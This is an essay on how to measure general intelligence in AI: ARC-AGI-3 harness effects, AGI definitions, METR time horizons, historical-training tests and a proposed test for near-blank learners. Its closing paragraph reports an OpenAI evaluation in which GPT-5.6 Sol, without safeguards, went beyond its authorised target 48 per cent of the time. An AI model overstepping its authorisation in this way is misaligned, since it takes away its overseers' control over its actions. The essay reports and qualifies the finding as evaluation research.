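A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes its actions back. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories into summaries, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

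OpenAI had complained in July that the official harness made its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, work out the game again at every move. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. With private reasoning and summaries switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote a sixth as much. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the higher score with the 30.2 per cent of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but Opus 5 played the private games, which are harder.

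Astra's two headline scores also come from different effort settings. At the "high" setting, it scored 54.8 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the other, so the harness makes a bigger difference than the headline scores suggest. With the Standard harness, it did better with its private reasoning switched off (35.2 per cent) than at the "low" setting (17.5 per cent). Perhaps without private reasoning it wrote more of its thinking in its replies, which the harness kept. If so, the Standard harness largely tests how well a model records its thinking in its replies.

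People playing these games remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the 99.9 per cent is the fairer figure for comparing Astra with people. The Standard score is better for comparing Astra with other models because they all faced the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, when the like-for-like figure was 62.7 per cent.

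With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after machines could finish the games, and acknowledges that they did not. However, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that thinking between moves does not count as an action. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 private games. A human tester cost about $13 a game, plus $5 for each game completed.

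ARC Prize calls Astra meaningful progress but doesn't claim it is AGI, which the organisation defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. ARC Prize says this doesn't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. It also said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

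A more important reason for caution about near-blank starts is that the score counts Astra's actions in a new game but not the experience it had before the game began. The score is strong evidence that a heavily trained model can learn an unfamiliar game efficiently, and people who said language models could never do this were wrong. But it is not evidence of how much a learner could do without that training.

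### Breadth

ARC tests one important ability, and a machine could have that ability but lack others. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, therefore start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, an account of human abilities that grew out of Cattell's distinction between fluid and crystallized intelligence. They define AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The definition covers ten abilities, each worth 10 per cent:

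- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- vision
- hearing
- speed

GPT-4 scored 27 per cent in total and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. Newer models would probably score higher overall.

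The ten separate scores are more useful than the total. A person who could form no new memories would need constant care, but a machine with the same failure loses only 10 points. The total can also rise because a system improves further at what it already does well. Equal weights are simple, but nobody has shown that a mind consists of ten equally important parts.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), an earlier paper by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a scale that combines breadth with performance. A general system is "competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks, "expert" at the 90th percentile and "virtuoso" at the 99th. The lowest level, "emerging", is about equal to an unskilled person. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, notes that Morris and colleagues placed leading language models at the emerging level and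 found no system at the competent level. That judgement is now old. The scale also doesn't specify which tasks to use, so two examiners could put the same system at different levels.

Another framework from Google DeepMind, published in 2026, divides general intelligence into ten faculties, including learning, metacognition and social cognition. It recommends comparing a system with the whole spread of scores from a representative group of adults. This should define "human level" more clearly than a single average would, because people's abilities are also uneven. The framework is a plan for testing, so much of its value will depend on the tests people build for it.

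Bakshi, a lawyer, thinks even a broad battery of tests would not be enough. He lists 23 requirements of general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and argues that progress on one can't substitute for progress on another. He is right that one benchmark can't establish general intelligence, but his list would be hard to use as a test. He calls it a map of candidates and expects some to turn out less fundamental than they look.

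### Problems nobody has solved

A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had worked on since the 1970s. The conjecture is that any network that stays connected when any one link is removed has a collection of loops that together use each link exactly twice. The edges of a cube are an easy case, because the loops around its six faces use every edge twice.

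If mathematicians confirm a proof like this, it is excellent evidence of mathematical reasoning but weaker evidence of general intelligence. The same model, Sol, scored 7.8 per cent on ARC's games, and even with its memory switched on it did worse than OpenAI's estimate for the average tester. People also choose which problems to give a model, and companies are more likely to announce successes than failures.

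A new game can test adaptation to something less specialised than mathematics, but its release date is a poor measure of its novelty. OpenAI cites Sol's win in a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended. However, the game is a sequel, and people had already written a great deal about the original. ARC's comparison of program lengths is a better measure, although it compares the games only with each other and not with a model's training data.

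Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on text from before 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Success would be remarkable, but a model that failed could still reason at a human level, because almost every physicist of the time failed too.

The test is also hard to run fairly. Modern introductions to old books and misdated documents in archives can expose the AI to later knowledge. The examiner can also give away part of the answer by choosing the question. If physicists in 1911 had a thousand unexplained observations to choose from, an examiner who mentions only the odd orbit of Mercury supplies about ten bits of information, enough to make a blind search a thousand times shorter.

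In 2026 Michael Hla trained a small model on text from before 1900 and asked it about observations that led to relativity and quantum theory. Some of its answers resembled the right ideas, but it did not work out either theory. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford built a larger model, talkie, from text published before 1931. After seeing examples in its prompt, it could write a few very simple programs in Python, a language from the 1990s. They also found that its training had included some information about later events. Both models learned from far less text than today's leading ones, so it is too early to draw conclusions from what they failed to discover.

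A model of this kind doesn't have a near-blank start either, because it learns from centuries of human writing. Historical tests can help separate discovery from recall, but they don't show what a learner could do without that writing.

### Long tasks

Most exam questions take minutes, whereas a job may require someone to keep track of a plan for weeks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses time horizons to measure how well models handle longer tasks. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take rather than how long the model works, at which the model should succeed half the time.

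GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes, GPT-5's was about 3.5 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6's (released in February 2026) was about 12 hours. METR could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January 2026 collection would take a person eight hours or more. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is longer than any METR has tested.

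The estimate then becomes very uncertain. Suppose a model completes 80 per cent of eight-hour tasks and 14 of 20 sixteen-hour tasks, or 70 per cent. Continuing the usual S-shaped curve gives a horizon of about 48 hours. One more success on the sixteen-hour tasks would raise that 70 per cent to 75 and the horizon to about 226 hours. Longer tasks would solve the problem, but METR would have to pay experts to spend weeks on each one, and some of the experts would give up.

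A long horizon is good evidence that a model can plan, notice its mistakes and recover from them. But most of the tasks have results that a program can score, and succeeding half the time is too unreliable for most jobs. The horizon also measures what a model can do, regardless of how it learned to do it. A system that had practised similar software projects for the equivalent of a thousand years could have a longer horizon than one that learned to do them in a month.

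### Shortcuts and moving standards

A machine can reach a correct answer without understanding the problem. If every maze in a test has its exit on the right, a program that always turns right will pass. Testers usually prevent this by changing the problem so that the shortcut fails. A theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows why this can work.

Suppose pressing a button sometimes opens a door. An examiner asks an agent to choose one of two goals and achieve it: the door opens at most 20 times in 100 presses, or it opens more than 20 times. The examiner repeats the question with 21, 22 and so on. If the agent switches its choice at about 70, the examiner can infer that the button works about 70 per cent of the time. An agent that chooses well across many such goals must have learned how its world works, whatever its design.

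The theorem limits how wrong this hidden knowledge can be. If an agent achieves goals of up to 100 steps at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent, its estimate for such a button is off by at most about 7 percentage points. The theorem gives no useful limit for an agent that only pursues one-step goals. The proof assumes a finite world that the agent can see completely and whose rules don't change. Still, the theorem is a good reason to teach a machine one world and then give it many long, unexpected goals there. Marcus's question of whether a Go program could deliberately lose is a simple test of this kind.

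Low scores can mislead too. A person sees ARC's games as pictures, while a model may receive 4,096 numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, determines the scores. The foundation disagrees. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent alone and 97.1 per cent with a harness that people had designed using other games, with the board in the same format both times. In another game it scored 0 per cent either way. The first result shows that the format did not make success impossible, but a low score might still come from trouble reading the board.

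People who think machines already reason often complain that sceptics change the standard whenever a machine meets it. Researchers did lose interest in the imitation game as a measure of intelligence, and ARC is on its third version. Changing the standard is sometimes reasonable, because a test can turn out to measure something other than intelligence, as the imitation game's five-minute conversation did. ARC Prize also said in advance what a perfect ARC-AGI-3 score would not prove. But if sceptics can never name a result that would change their minds, nobody can check their claim about machines. The fairest solution is for both sides to agree on the test and how to interpret its results before anyone runs it.

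### A test for a near-blank learner

None of these standards directly tests whether a machine with a near-blank start can reach human-level intelligence. BabyTheorist limits what its learners observe, but its world is a small grid. CompressARC and the Tiny Recursive Model do without text, but only for coloured puzzles. A better test could combine the strongest features of the existing ones:

1. **Audit the start.** Outside examiners inspect the program, its initial weights, its reward and any simulator. They run it before training, when it should do no better than chance, and check that no part of it has already learned from human data.
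2. **Cap the experience.** The learner gets no more than a person does by the age of eighteen, about 350 million waking seconds, with a matching limit on words. The total includes the experience of every copy. Teachers may help, but their words count.
3. **Write new tasks after training ends.** People who don't know how the learner works design unfamiliar games, tools, an invented language and practical problems, with several long goals in each.
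4. **Test people as well.** A representative group of adults gets the same instructions, aids and number of attempts. The results include those who give up, and both people and machine keep their memories between moves.
5. **Repeat the test months later.** The learner faces new tasks that build on the earlier ones, and examiners check what it has forgotten.

The audit can't rely on size alone, because a very short code can hold a lot of innate skill, as it did in Shuvaev's experiments. Examiners could also train a fresh copy of the AI in a simulated world with different physics. If the AI learned well in the ordinary world but hardly at all in the altered one, its designers had probably built in more knowledge than they admitted.

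The examiners should also record the experience the developers used to design the learner. If the developers trained a million earlier versions to find a good starting point, as Dupoux and colleagues suggest, it seems fair to leave the experience used in that search out of the cap, since a child doesn't have to repeat evolution. But anyone estimating how soon such a machine could arrive needs to include it.

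The test also needs many tasks. Even with 100, a machine that solves 60 could easily have scored ten points higher or lower by chance, so a few impressive demonstrations would not be enough.

| Result | What would follow |
|---|---|
| It starts at chance and matches the median adult on most kinds of new task, within the cap | Strong evidence that a near-blank start can be enough |
| It matches adults only after thousands of times more experience | Such learning is possible, but may be fast only where simulators are good |
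| It does well only on tasks like those it practised | It has useful skills, but not general intelligence |
| It does well at first but can't build on what it learned | It lacks the continual learning that people have |
| It fails | Weak evidence against the claim, and stronger if many different designs also fail |

The examiners would also have to report how long training took and how much of it happened in simulators, because a pass within the cap would not by itself prove that learning can be quick. A machine that passed after two weeks of training would be good evidence for Byrnes's view of how fast learning can be. One that needed twenty years in a robot body would support only the claim that an AI can learn human-level intelligence from a near-blank start.

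Passing the test would not show that the machine was wise either. The bookkeeper might have done very well on it, because the examiners choose the goals and can check the answers to most of the tasks within days.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model stays within its instructions when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time, even though it could apparently solve a problem that had defeated mathematicians for decades. OpenAI reports that Astra never went beyond its target, but this was the company's own test and covered only one kind of situation.
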